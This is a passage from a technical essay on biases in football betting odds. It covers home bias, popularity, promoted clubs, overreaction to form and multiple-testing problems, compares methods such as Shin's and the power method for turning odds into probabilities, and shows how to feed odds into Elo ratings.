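In eight of the 12 countries, domestic bookmakers' odds on a home win by the national team implied a different probability from neutral bookmakers' odds. The differences ranged from 4% in the Czech Republic to 13% in Denmark. Customers got worse odds on their own team in Denmark, Bulgaria, Italy and Spain, and better odds in France, Sweden and the Netherlands. The same pattern appeared in away matches for Denmark, France and Sweden. The domestic odds were no more accurate than the neutral ones at predicting results, so local knowledge does not explain the differences.

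Each national team played only eight or nine matches in the sample, and each country was represented by one bookmaker. Braun and Kvasnicka also had no data on stakes, so they could not check directly which kind of sentiment affected the odds. Still, this is the clearest evidence that bookmakers adjust odds to their customers' loyalties, because the study compares odds within matches.

A ranking of national teams based on the Danish bookmaker's odds would place Denmark too high, and one based on the Swedish bookmaker's odds would place Sweden too low. Researchers can avoid most of this error by leaving out bookmakers from the two countries playing. Averaging the odds of bookmakers from many countries also reduces it.

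### Promoted clubs

A newly promoted club has no recent results in its new division, and it may have replaced many of its players over the summer. Its early odds are therefore based on weaker evidence than its opponents' odds. According to Winkelmann and colleagues, Deutscher and others (2018) found that betting on promoted clubs at the start of the season was profitable in Germany between 2012 and 2016.

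Such a study has only about 100 bets, from four seasons with two or three promoted clubs each and ten early matches per club. At odds of about 4, the average return has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Some English evidence also suggests that odds are less reliable early in the season. Goddard and Asimakopoulos (2004) found inefficient odds at the start and end of seasons in the 1990s. In Forrest and others (2005), a statistical model beat the odds at the very start of the season but not over the whole season.

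If the German result is right, a ranking based on odds from August places promoted clubs too low. The error shrinks as results come in. If the odds underrate a club by 30 Elo points in its first ten matches and rate it correctly afterwards, its average rating over a 34-match season is only about 9 points too low.

### Recent form

Good results are evidence that a team is strong, but they also partly reflect luck. The market overreacts if the odds move further than the results justify. Wheatcroft tested for overreaction in 136,011 matches from 20 European leagues between 2005/06 and 2017/18.

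His measure, the Combined Odds Distribution (COD) statistic, compares a team's points so far in the season with what its odds had implied. He simulated each of the team's earlier matches 512 times, using the normalised probabilities. The statistic is the share of simulated points totals that were lower than the real one, with equal totals counting as half. A team that has collected more points than in 90% of its simulations scores 0.9.

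The score measures results against expectations and can differ sharply from league position. In the 2017/18 Premier League, Burnley, whom most people had expected to struggle, finished seventh with a high score, while Chelsea and Arsenal finished fifth and sixth with low scores.

A high score could mean that a team was lucky or that the odds had underrated it. Wheatcroft found that teams with low scores were better bets, and that backing the lowest three tenths of home teams or the lowest two tenths of away teams made a profit over the whole period. If bettors and bookmakers were slow to notice underrated teams, those with high scores would have continued to beat their odds instead.

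The favourite-longshot bias can't explain this pattern, because teams with low scores tend to have longer odds, which are usually worse value. The average overround hardly varied with the score either. The profits depend on Wheatcroft's use of the highest odds available from any bookmaker, which a customer can't always get. The difference between teams with high and low scores is therefore stronger evidence of overreaction than the profits are.

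Wheatcroft also used logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds in favour of a result. In the model for home wins, the coefficient was −0.166 on the home team's score and +0.136 on the away team's, with the implied probability held constant. If the score of a home team with a 45% chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the betting odds stay the same, its chance falls by about 3.3 percentage points. The scores improved the forecasts significantly but added very little compared with the betting odds. Dropping both scores worsened the model's fit by 44.5 on Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra variables, whereas dropping the implied probability worsened it by about 5,745.

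Wheatcroft suggests that bettors believe too strongly in a "hot hand", the idea that success makes further success more likely. They may also react to a league position that is better or worse than a team's play deserved. He therefore counted all of a team's earlier matches in the season, but counting only its most recent matches, from the last four to the last 20, gave similar returns. The results do not show whether bettors respond to the league table or to the latest scores.

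For a home team with a 45% chance, the difference of 3.3 points is worth about 18 Elo points. A ranking based on one weekend's odds would therefore place clubs too high during an unexpectedly good run and too low during an unexpectedly bad one. Averaging the odds over a longer period reduces the error if the club's form changes. But if a club exceeds expectations all season, as Burnley did, even a full season's average may overrate it.

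## How many reported biases are chance findings

Much of the evidence on home teams, popular clubs and promoted clubs comes from a few seasons of one league. Winkelmann and colleagues list 20 earlier studies of biases in the odds of Europe's top divisions, 13 of which cover five seasons or fewer. In samples of that size, luck can produce an apparent bias or hide a real one.

### Two ways to test for a bias

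One method is to regress the outcome of each bet on its normalised probability and a variable for the suspected bias, such as the venue, like Forrest and Simmons did. If the odds allow correctly for the venue, its coefficient should be close to zero. In the Premier League from 2005/06 to 2018/19, Winkelmann and colleagues estimated a home coefficient of 0.136 in a logistic regression, with a standard error of 0.051. For a team with a 45% chance of winning, that corresponds to a difference of about 3.4 percentage points.

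The other method is to place imaginary bets of equal size on every team of a certain kind and calculate the average return. If this differs from the average return on other bets, it suggests a bias.

Returns are very noisy. The payout on a bet at odds D that wins with probability p has a variance of D²p(1 − p). At odds of 5.00 and an expected payout of 0.95, p is 0.19 and the variance is 25 × 0.19 × 0.81 = 3.85, which gives a standard deviation of 1.96. A Premier League season has 380 matches, and the average return on 380 such bets has a standard error of

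1.96 / √380 = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. The expected return is −5%, but a single season could easily produce anything from −25% to +15%, and nearly one season in three would show a profit. At odds of 1.50, the standard error is a little under 4 points.

A regression on the same results is subject to the same noise, but it can account for it better. Hegarty and Whelan give less weight to bets with long odds, whose payouts vary most, and allow for the correlation between the three bets on each match. Winkelmann and colleagues treat the bets on the two teams as independent, although at most one can win. By a rough calculation, this makes the standard error of the home effect about a quarter too small. Correcting it would put the Premier League estimate about 2.1 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.7.

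### False alarms and missed biases

Researchers usually call an estimated bias significant if chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. About one test in 20 will therefore give a false positive when the odds are correct. Testing for a single bias separately in each of 14 seasons gives a 51% chance of at least one false positive. Repeating this in five leagues takes 70 tests and raises the chance to 97%.

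Tests on small samples also miss real biases. Suppose the odds understate home teams' chances by 2.5 percentage points in every match, about the raw gap in Forrest and Simmons's Spanish data. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would detect this bias.

| Matches | Standard error of the share of home wins | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|
| 380 (one season) | 2.6 points | 17% |
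| 1,520 (four seasons) | 1.3 points | 50% |
| 5,320 (fourteen seasons) | 0.7 points | 95% |

In a single season, a measured gap is statistically significant only if it is about 5 points or more. A one-season study that correctly detects this bias will therefore report at least twice its true size, and anyone who uses that estimate to correct odds will overcorrect.

The table also shows why it is hard to tell whether a bias persists. An error that stayed at 2.5 points for 14 seasons would be statistically significant in only two or three of them. A bias that appears in a few scattered seasons could therefore be temporary, permanent but small, or a false alarm. Pooling the seasons is the best way to test whether there was an error on average.

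### Fourteen seasons in five leagues

Winkelmann and colleagues applied both methods to 25,564 matches in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the pooled regressions, they found a favourite-longshot bias everywhere except Germany, a home effect in England, Germany and Spain, and a popularity effect only in Spain. Most of these effects came from a few seasons. For example, the home coefficient in England averaged 0.33 over the first six seasons and almost exactly zero over the last eight.

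They also calculated the returns on six simple rules: backing home teams, backing much more popular teams, and betting on or against promoted clubs, at home or away. Six of the 30 combinations of rule and league made a profit over the whole period. They stressed this result in the first version of the paper, from August 2020, whose abstract reports profitable strategies "throughout the full observation period".

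The profits were small compared with the random variation in returns. The largest, 6.3%, came from backing promoted clubs away from home in Germany. That rule involved about 526 bets, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points at odds of around 5. The same rule lost 20.4% in Italy and 21.7% in England. Backing popular teams earned 4.0% in Italy and 2.6% in England, with standard errors of about 3 percentage points if the odds averaged 1.40.

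Another weakness of the popularity test is that it measures a club's support by its average attendance in the same season, which nobody knows until the season ends. Clubs that do better than expected tend to attract larger crowds, so this measure can make popular clubs look underrated even if the odds were right at the time.

In December 2020, Winkelmann and colleagues replaced the paper with a revised version, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football*, which examines whether the inefficiencies come from bookmakers' mispricing or pure chance. They added a simulation of an efficient market and found barely more inefficient periods in the real data than the simulation predicted.

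The season-by-season results for England in the first version already suggest that many of the reported biases are chance findings. Each of the 14 seasons has 11 coefficients, excluding the constant and the coefficient on the implied probability, which makes 154 in total. Eight are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce 7.7 on average. At the 10% level, 15 are significant, against an expected 15.4. The number is clearly higher than chance predicts only at the 1% level, where five are significant against an expected 1.5. Three of those five concern home advantage or attendance, for which the standard errors are too small.

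*Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, also uses simulations to examine how small samples can make an inefficient market look efficient. It concludes that significant effects in single seasons are likely even if the market is fully efficient, and that the inefficiencies in the real data neither persisted nor followed a pattern across leagues.

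This is good evidence against treating each season with a statistically significant bias as a discovery. It is weaker evidence that the odds contain no lasting errors, because a single season of one league has too few matches to reveal most errors of a plausible size.

### Why two tests of the same odds can disagree

The choice of regression can also affect whether a study finds a bias. Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, compare two regressions used in earlier research, one that explains results by normalised probabilities and one that uses the inverse of the decimal odds. Using large samples of football and tennis bets and realistic simulations, they show that the first is a good test of whether all bets have the same expected return, while the second is biased against finding a favourite-longshot bias.

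Suppose the true probabilities in a match are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the bookmaker adds 2.3 percentage points to each before setting the odds. The inverse odds are then 0.623, 0.223 and 0.223. The expected payout per unit staked is 0.96 on the favourite and 0.90 on the other two outcomes, so the odds have a favourite-longshot bias. But the inverse odds of the favourite exceed those of the outsider by 0.40, the same as the difference in their true probabilities. A regression on inverse odds would therefore have a slope of 1, and a researcher who takes that as the sign of unbiased odds would miss the bias.

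The normalised probabilities are 0.583 and 0.209, a difference of 0.374. The slope is therefore 0.40/0.374, or 1.07, which shows the bias. If every bet had the same expected payout of 0.935, the slope would be 1 with normalised probabilities and 0.935 with inverse odds, so 1 is the wrong benchmark for inverse odds.

The logistic regression that Winkelmann and colleagues use has a different problem. It models the logarithm of the odds in favour of winning as a straight-line function of the normalised probability. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, this logarithm follows a curve, rising by 0.41 between 50% and 60% but by 0.81 between 80% and 90%. Fitting a straight line to this curve makes outcomes at about 30% look slightly overrated and outcomes at about 70% slightly underrated. The paper's results for England show this pattern, so part of the favourite-longshot bias it reports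 may come from the model.

### A stricter threshold for significance

Betting researchers often test many rules on the same data. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviews 628 tests of simple betting rules from 46 papers. The rules are for point-spread bets, mostly on American football and basketball, in which each side has close to a 50% chance. At the usual odds, a bettor must win 52.4% of these bets to break even.

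They recommend counting a result as significant only if it is more than 3 standard errors from the value being tested, instead of the usual 1.96. One basis for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. It requires 3.95 standard errors for 628 tests and slightly more than 3 for 20. The 3.95 threshold is too strict because many of the 628 tests are nearly identical.

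| Result | Share of tests at the usual threshold | Share at 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate differs from 50% | 18% | 3% |
| Rule is profitable | 7% | 0% |

If luck were the only cause, about 5% of the tests would have rejected a 50% win rate at the usual significance threshold. More than 5% did, which may be due partly to real errors in the odds and partly to selective publication. Vandenbruaene and colleagues found fewer results within one standard error of 50% than chance would produce, which suggests that researchers or journals leave such results out. Researchers also tend to test variations of a rule that has already worked. Profits were largest in the smallest samples and disappeared in the largest.

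Bets on home underdogs in American playoff games won more than 70% of the time in the original sample. Other researchers tested bets on home teams in playoff games using data from later seasons and a large basketball sample, and found that the win rate did not differ significantly from 50%.

Some errors look more durable. In 20 of 22 tests that backed every underdog, underdogs beat the spread more than half the time. The samples overlap, so the tests amount to far fewer than 22 independent ones, but Vandenbruaene and colleagues accept that the market underrates underdogs by too little to exploit.

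The stricter threshold also misses more real biases. With 14 seasons of data, the chance of detecting the earlier table's error of 2.5 percentage points falls from 95% to about 74%.

### A biased probability without a profitable bet

Whelan calls a betting market weakly efficient if there is no easy way to make money from it, and strongly efficient if all bets on a contest have the same expected return. Studies that look for profitable betting rules test weak efficiency, but reading probabilities from odds by normalisation requires strong efficiency.

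Because of the bookmaker's margin, odds can be biased without offering a profitable bet. Suppose a club has a normalised probability of 50% and odds of 1.90. A bet on it makes money on average only if its true chance of winning is above 52.6%. If the true chance is 52%, a search for profitable betting rules will correctly find none, but a researcher who estimates the club's strength from those odds will still underrate it by about 11 Elo points.

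A profitable betting rule does not prove that the average odds are wrong. Wheatcroft's profits depended on the highest odds from any bookmaker, not on the market average that researchers normally use to rate teams.

Returns also exaggerate errors at long odds. A one-percentage-point error in the probability changes the expected return by 1.5 percentage points at odds of 1.50 and by 10 at odds of 10. Returns therefore need converting to errors in probability before they can be used to judge how far a rating is wrong.

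### Which biases have strong statistical support

The next table applies the threshold of 3 standard errors to the main pooled estimates. The first four rows use Hegarty and Whelan's sample, and the last uses the Premier League regression by Winkelmann and colleagues.

| Finding | Matches | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1X2 bets on the likeliest outcomes return more than bets on the least likely | 84,230 | 7.8 |
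| Asian handicap bets show the reverse pattern | 84,230 | 2.5 |
| Draws return more than home wins of the same probability | 84,230 | 2.2 |
| Away teams return more than home teams of the same probability | 84,230 | 0.7 |
| Premier League odds underrate home teams | 5,320 | 2.7, or about 2.1 after correction |

Only the favourite-longshot bias in 1X2 odds passes. The advantage of draws remains uncertain despite the large sample, but the disagreement model predicted it, so it is more credible than a pattern found by searching. Overreaction to recent results also has strong support. In Wheatcroft's 136,011 matches, adding the two teams' scores improved the fit by an amount that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion samples.

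The evidence on popular clubs is thinner. Forrest and Simmons used four Spanish seasons, and Winkelmann and colleagues found the same effect in Spain over the next fourteen. The second sample is separate, but the analysis relies on same-season attendance, and the effect was significant in only three of the seasons. The claim that odds underrate promoted clubs early in the season comes from four German seasons. Winkelmann and colleagues found this bias in three of the fourteen seasons they studied.

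Braun and Kvasnicka's evidence on national teams also comes from a small sample, but chance in match results affects it much less, because they estimate price differences between bookmakers, which do not depend on who won.

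## Removing the margin and the bias from odds

The favourite-longshot bias is well established and depends mainly on the odds, so a formula can correct much of it. Normalisation does not correct the bias, because it reduces the inverse odds of every outcome by the same proportion. The alternatives reduce the inverse odds of longshots by a larger proportion. Most need only the odds on the match, but some also need past odds and results to estimate how strong the bias has been.

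In the formulas below, r is an outcome's inverse odds, B is the overround and p is the estimated probability. For the example match with odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00, the inverse odds are 0.667, 0.238 and 0.143, and B is 1.048.

### Formulas that need only the odds

The simplest alternative subtracts the same amount from the inverse of each outcome's odds. In the example this amount is a third of the excess, or 0.016, which gives probabilities of 65.1%, 22.2% and 12.7%. The expected payout at odds D is 1 − 0.016D, which falls steadily as the odds lengthen. At very long odds the estimated probability becomes negative.

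Another rule divides the ratio r/(1 − r) by the same number for every outcome, 1.096 in the example, and converts the results back into probabilities of 64.6%, 22.2% and 13.2%.

Shin's method has a theory behind it. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out the model. A share z of the stakes comes from insiders who know the result. Each of the other customers is certain that one particular outcome will happen, and the share who back an outcome happens to equal its true probability. The bookmaker's expected payment on an outcome is therefore D(zp + (1 − z)p²). Competition or a regulator fixes the overround, and within that limit the bookmaker chooses the odds that minimise its total expected payment. If the bookmaker also makes no profit on average, the odds satisfy

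zp + (1 − z)p² = r²/B,

and solving for p gives

p = (√(z² + 4(1 − z)r²/B) − z) / (2(1 − z)).

The remaining unknown, z, is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A computer finds it by improving an initial guess. In the example, z is 0.024, and the probabilities are 64.7%, 22.3% and 12.9%. Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan (2025) derived related formulas that avoid the search.

The power method raises every inverse odds to the same power:

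p = r^k, with k chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the example, k is 1.055, which gives probabilities of 65.2%, 22.0% and 12.8%. A power above 1 shrinks small numbers proportionally more than large ones and never makes them negative. But the method doesn't explain why a bookmaker would set odds this way.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi propose an equal-confidence method in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. They treat each inverse odds like a percentage estimated from a sample of size n, which has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). For n they use the number of independent bets on the outcome. They also assume that the bookmaker wants the same profit whatever the result, which requires the bets on each outcome to be proportional to r. The standard error is then proportional to √(1 − r), and the method lowers every inverse odds by the same number s of these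 standard errors:

p = r − s√(1 − r), where s = (B − 1) / (sum of √(1 − r) over the outcomes).

In the example, the three square roots are 0.577, 0.873 and 0.926, so s is 0.048/2.376, or 0.020. The probabilities are 65.5%, 22.1% and 12.4%.

The reasoning behind this formula is doubtful. Bookmakers often accept unbalanced stakes. Whelan cites Flepp and others (2016), who found that customers overwhelmingly bet on more than 2.5 goals and that bookmakers took the risk. It is also unclear why the number of bets should determine the uncertainty of the price, since a bet on an outcome is not an observation of how often it happens. The formula can produce negative probabilities too, although this forced Goto and colleagues to fall back on normalisation in fewer than 0.1% of cases. It may still be a good approximation. The R package *implied* now includes it alongside Shin's method and the power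 method.

### A model fitted to past results

Goto and colleagues also propose a model with a single parameter, the exponent β:

p = r^β / (sum of r^β over the outcomes).

The model uses the exponent β that gives the highest probability to the actual results of past matches. When β is 1, the model is the same as normalisation. A larger β moves probability from longshots to favourites, so β measures the strength of the bias. The power method uses the same formula but sets the exponent separately for each match so that the sum in the denominator is 1.

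The ratio between two outcomes' chances is raised to the power β. In the example, the inverse odds of a home win are 4.67 times those of an away win. With β = 1.12, the estimate for the bookmakers Bet&Win and William Hill, a home win becomes 4.67^1.12, or 5.6, times as likely as an away win. The probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win are then 66.9%, 21.1% and 11.9%.

This model needs a large file of past results, preferably with odds from the same bookmaker, and it assumes that the bias stays the same. It can also overcorrect for the bias. A 66.9% chance at odds of 1.50 has an expected payout of 1.004, so the bet would make a small profit on average, whereas bets on the strongest favourites lost 2% in Hegarty and Whelan's data. An exponent of 1.12 may be too large for a bookmaker whose overround is only 1.048.

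### How far the estimates differ

The next table shows the estimates for the example match. The last column is the Elo gap between the teams before adjusting for home advantage.

| Method | Home | Draw | Away | Expected payout on an away win | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 63.6% | 22.7% | 13.6% | 0.95 | 191 |
| Shin | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.9% | 0.91 | 199 |
| Power | 65.2% | 22.0% | 12.8% | 0.90 | 202 |
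| Equal-confidence | 65.5% | 22.1% | 12.4% | 0.87 | 205 |
| Fitted, β = 1.12 | 66.9% | 21.1% | 11.9% | 0.83 | 215 |

The methods differ more when the teams are less evenly matched. At odds of 1.20, 7.00 and 15.00, the outsider's chance of winning is 6.4% with normalisation, 5.6% with Shin's method, 5.4% with the power method and 4.9% with the equal-confidence method. Switching from normalisation to the equal-confidence method cuts that chance by almost a quarter and widens the Elo gap from 327 to 361 points.

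Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, examined measures of match uncertainty, which economists use to study what attracts spectators. He found that normalisation, Shin's method and regression models gave probabilities different enough to lead to contradictory conclusions.

The methods that use only the odds share the weakness of estimating the bias from the overround, so they make a large correction when the margin is large and almost none when it is small. If the example match had the same normalised probabilities but an overround of 1.069, the average in Hegarty and Whelan's sample, the estimates for the home and away teams would be as follows.

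| Method | Home | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Shin | 65.2% | 12.6% |
| Power | 65.9% | 12.5% |
| Equal-confidence | 66.4% | 11.9% |

Correcting the example by the errors measured in that sample gives win probabilities of about 66.6% for the home team and 12.1% for the away team. Shin's method makes a little more than half of that correction, the power method about three quarters, and the equal-confidence method roughly all of it. This check is rough because the sample averages combine many kinds of matches.

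The link between margin and bias is also uncertain. Bookmakers' margins fell between 2011/12 and 2021/22 without a clear fall in the bias. If the bias stayed the same, formulas that use only the odds would have corrected for too little of it in the later seasons. A fitted exponent avoids this problem, as long as the researcher updates it.

### Whether Shin's method needs insiders

Shin's method also estimates z, which researchers have used to measure insider betting. Across the 84,230 matches, Whelan found an average z of 3.5%. League averages ranged from 2.4% in the Premier League, where the average overround was 1.048, to 4.7% in Scotland's fourth tier, where it was 1.093. The correlation between z and the overround in individual matches was 0.99, so the method adds almost no information about insiders beyond the size of the margin.

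The assumption that bookmakers make no profit explains this. Suppose a contest between two equal teams has no insiders and an overround of 1.05. The bookmaker makes a profit, but the formula assumes there is none, so it gives a z of 5%, as if insiders accounted for the margin. Real bookmakers keep a substantial share of stakes. The owner of Paddy Power reported a margin of 11.8% for its British and Irish sports betting in 2023.

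The estimates also imply implausible winnings. Whelan considers a weaker insider, who knows the result of one match in ten and otherwise bets at random. This insider would earn about 11% per bet, while the professional betting firm StarLizard reportedly aims for 1% to 3%. A z of 3.5% would mean that 35% of all stakes came from such insiders.

Goto and colleagues test Shin's premise in another way. They prove that the odds in his model approach fair odds as the share of insiders falls to zero. They infer that a bookmaker with a small overround should have less accurate odds, because it has fewer insiders whose bets could correct its prices. For each bookmaker and season, they compare the average overround with the log-loss of the probabilities. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the conversion method, and none was close to significant. They were also positive, whereas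 the inference implies a negative correlation, since a higher log-loss means a worse forecast.

This result does not support Shin's premise, but it is only weak evidence against it. The p-values imply a sample of about 60 combinations of bookmaker and season, which is too few to rule out a modest correlation in either direction. More importantly, the bookmaker in Shin's model already knows the true chances and sets its odds before anyone bets. Insiders affect its margins but give it no new information, so the model does not predict that odds will be less accurate with fewer insiders. Whelan's evidence against the premise is stronger.

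An older study suggests that a high margin may go with poor forecasts. In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) compared eight bookmakers on 6,473 English matches. One bookmaker, whose average overround of about 1.13 was near the top of the range, was clearly less accurate than the rest. Vovk and Zhdanov suggest that a large margin reduces the need for accurate odds and makes normalised probabilities less precise. The comparison cannot establish a general rule because it includes only one such bookmaker.

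Shin's formula can still work if there are no insiders, because the disagreement model leads to an equation of the same form. With the bookmaker's costs c and the spread of beliefs d, that equation is

p² + dp = (1 − c)r².

Dividing Shin's equation by 1 − z gives

p² + (z/(1 − z))p = r²/(B(1 − z)).

The two are identical if d = z/(1 − z) and 1 − c = 1/(B(1 − z)). In the example, a z of 2.4% has the same effect as costs of 2.2% and beliefs that spread 2.5 percentage points either side of the true chance. A researcher can therefore use the formula without assuming that insiders are betting, and should judge it by how well its probabilities forecast results.

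### Tests on football results

Štrumbelj (2014), in *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds*, ran an early test on football. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, report that he showed Shin's probabilities were on average better forecasts than normalised ones, and that Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) reached the same conclusion for tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing.

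Koning and Zijm's own results are more mixed. They tested Bet365's odds on home wins in England's and Spain's top divisions from 2002/03 to 2019/20 (6,840 matches in each). In a simple logistic regression on the English data, they could not reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 1% level for either normalisation or Shin's method. They rejected it for normalisation only after adding the home team's recent form and whether the match was at a weekend (p = 0.007, compared with 0.035 for Shin's method). The added variables were not significant, so this is weak evidence that Shin's method is unbiased in England and normalisation is not.

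In Spain, normalisation and Shin's method both failed once the regression allowed for a curved relationship. In the simpler regression without the curve, a home team with a normalised probability of 70% had an actual chance of about 74%, and one with a Shin probability of 70% had a chance of about 72%. Koning and Zijm attribute the remaining error to a bias against favourites. But they tested only home wins, so the error could also come from a bias in the odds for home teams, which no method in the table could remove.

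Goto and colleagues ran the largest test, using 90,014 matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons and the odds of five bookmakers. The table gives the fitted exponent for each bookmaker and the log-loss of four methods, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Bookmaker | Fitted exponent | Normalisation | Shin | Power | Equal-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | 1.06 | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
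| Bet365 | 1.08 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.12 | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| William Hill | 1.12 | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |
| Interwetten | 1.15 | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |

All five exponents are above 1, so every bookmaker's odds show the favourite-longshot bias, even those of Pinnacle, a sharp bookmaker. The bias is weakest at Pinnacle and strongest at Interwetten, and the improvement over normalisation grows with the bias. The sums of r^β in the fitted model average between 0.95 and 0.98. The power method requires this sum to be 1, so its exponent is usually smaller than the one fitted to past results.

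The equal-confidence method was significantly better than all the others at most bookmakers. The power method and Shin's method beat it at Bet365, and the power method also beat it at William Hill. The scores of these three methods differ by 0.00011 or less at four of the five bookmakers, so choosing among them matters less than replacing normalisation with any of them. One closed-form variant of Shin's method did worse than the original at four bookmakers, and its score of 1.00362 at Bet365 was only slightly better than normalisation's.

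On average, the power method is only very slightly more accurate than normalising the odds. For Bet365, it lowers the log-loss by 0.00038, which is equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result from 36.65% to 36.67%. This gain is about 0.4% of the improvement that normalised odds make over a forecast of one third for every outcome, which has a log-loss of 1.0986.

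Two methods can have similar average log-loss even when one makes errors that matter for longshots, because log-loss grows roughly with the square of an error and many matches have no big outsider whose probability needs correcting. Suppose the power method's probabilities for the example match are exactly right. Normalisation then overstates the away team's chance by 6% of its true value and puts the expected payout of a bet on an away win at 0.95 per unit staked instead of 0.90, but its expected log-loss is less than 0.0006 higher. The difference is negligible for forecasting ordinary matches, but it matters for pricing outsiders or measuring the gap between a champion and a weak club.

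The same test cannot show whether fitting an exponent is better than using the odds alone. For Bet365, the fitted model scored 1.00375, slightly worse than normalisation's 1.00372. This would be impossible if the model had been fitted and scored on the same matches used for normalisation, because the fitting could have chosen an exponent of 1, which is identical to normalisation. The paper does not state how the data were divided.

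Results on different sets of matches are not comparable at this level of precision. If the log-loss of individual matches has a standard deviation of about 0.4, the average over 90,000 matches has a standard error of about 0.0013, more than three times the gain at Bet365. Most of this variation cancels when two methods forecast the same matches, so the test could detect such small differences among methods that use only the odds. The fitted model scored 1.00333 at Interwetten, but its apparently large lead there may reflect a different set of matches.

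The paper also reports that its one-parameter model beat two existing, more flexible models, multinomial and ordered logistic regression, at every bookmaker. It describes both as taking the raw betting odds as inputs. A multinomial regression on the logarithms of the odds would include the one-parameter model as a special case, so it would be a fairer test of whether one parameter is enough.

### Too few draws

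Correcting the bias this way creates a new error in the probability of draws. Even in an evenly matched game, a draw usually has a probability below one third, so the formulas treat it as a longshot and lower its probability. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) compares seven bookmakers over ten Spanish seasons and shows that Shin's method tends to give draws a lower probability than normalisation does.

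Goto and colleagues compared the number of draws that each method predicted with the number that occurred. With normalisation, the two numbers did not differ significantly for any bookmaker. The power and equal-confidence methods predicted significantly too few draws for Bet365, Bet&Win and Interwetten, and Shin's original method did so for Bet365. The fitted model predicted significantly too few for every bookmaker except Pinnacle. Goto and colleagues conclude that the favourite-longshot bias is weaker for draws. This agrees with Hegarty and Whelan's finding that draws are slightly better bets than wins at the same probability.

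The disagreement model also predicts a smaller margin on most draws. Shin's formula does not capture this because it uses one z for all three outcomes, which is equivalent to assuming equal disagreement about each.

Goto and colleagues suggest giving draws their own exponent but have not tested this. With an exponent of 1.12 for the two teams and 1.08 for the draw, the example match would have probabilities of 66.1%, 22.1% and 11.8%. The draw's probability is a percentage point higher than in the original fitted model, and the away team's is almost the same.

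A separate exponent for the draw would change both how strongly the estimate responds to the draw odds and the total number of predicted draws. Deschamps and Gergaud found a reverse bias among draws, which suggests that the two may need different corrections. Multiplying the draw's term by a constant, also estimated from past results, would make it possible to correct them separately.

This side effect matters little for team ratings. Changing the draw exponent from 1.12 to 1.08 lowers the Elo gap in the example by about 3 points, because most of the added draw probability comes from the favourite but a draw still counts as half a win. Methods that predict too few draws can therefore still improve the estimated gap between unequal teams.

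### Errors specific to a team

Because all these methods treat equal odds alike, they cannot remove an error specific to one team, and they can even make it worse.

Suppose a popular club has a 45% chance of beating its visitor, with a 27% chance of a draw. A bookmaker with an expected payout of 0.95 on every bet would offer odds of 2.11, 3.52 and 3.39. If it shortens the club's odds to 2.00 because loyal fans will bet anyway, normalisation gives the club a 46.3% chance of winning. The power method gives 47.4%, but would have given 45.6% at the original odds. The power method's correction makes the estimate worse because the shortened odds make the club look like a stronger favourite and raise the overround.

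A researcher looking only at this match cannot detect the problem, because the same odds could come from a bookmaker with a slightly larger margin and a home team that really is a little stronger. An unusually high overround would be a clue only to someone who knew the bookmaker's normal margin, and the bookmaker could keep the overround normal by lengthening the other two odds.

A poor conversion from odds to probabilities can also make the odds look biased for or against particular teams when they are not. Popular clubs are often favourites, and normalisation underestimates favourites' chances of winning, so these clubs can seem to do better than their odds imply even if the bookmaker treats every club alike. Štrumbelj (2016) presents evidence against the claim that bookmakers favour better-supported teams, and argues that earlier results may have been misinterpreted. Researchers should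 therefore correct for the favourite-longshot bias before they test for a popularity effect.

Finding a real error of this kind requires other information, such as odds from other countries or the teams' earlier results. A researcher could add a club's popularity or recent form to the fitted model, but would need enough past matches to estimate each effect. Even a full season is rarely enough for a single club, because the standard error of its share of wins over 38 matches is about 8 percentage points, several times the error in the example.

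## Turning match odds into ratings of teams

Corrected odds still describe a single match, and many matches have no odds. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025) uses Elo ratings because bookmakers usually quote odds only shortly before a match and never on hypothetical fixtures. A rating built from past odds avoids this problem, since the difference between any two teams' ratings gives a forecast for a match between them.

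### An Elo rating fed with odds

Wunderlich and Memmert kept the Elo formula but replaced the match result with a value taken from the odds. If the normalised probabilities of a home win and a draw are p_H and p_D, the home team's "actual result" is

a_H = p_H + 0.5 p_D.

The rest of the update is standard, with a factor k and 80 points for home advantage. No real match result enters the ratings at any stage.

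Suppose the two teams in the match with odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00 both start at 1,000 points. Their ratings imply an expected result of 0.613 for the home team, but the odds imply 0.750. With k = 175, the home team gains 24 points and the away team loses 24, so the gap is now 48 points, compared with the 111 that the odds imply. A second match at the same ground with the same odds would widen the gap to 74.

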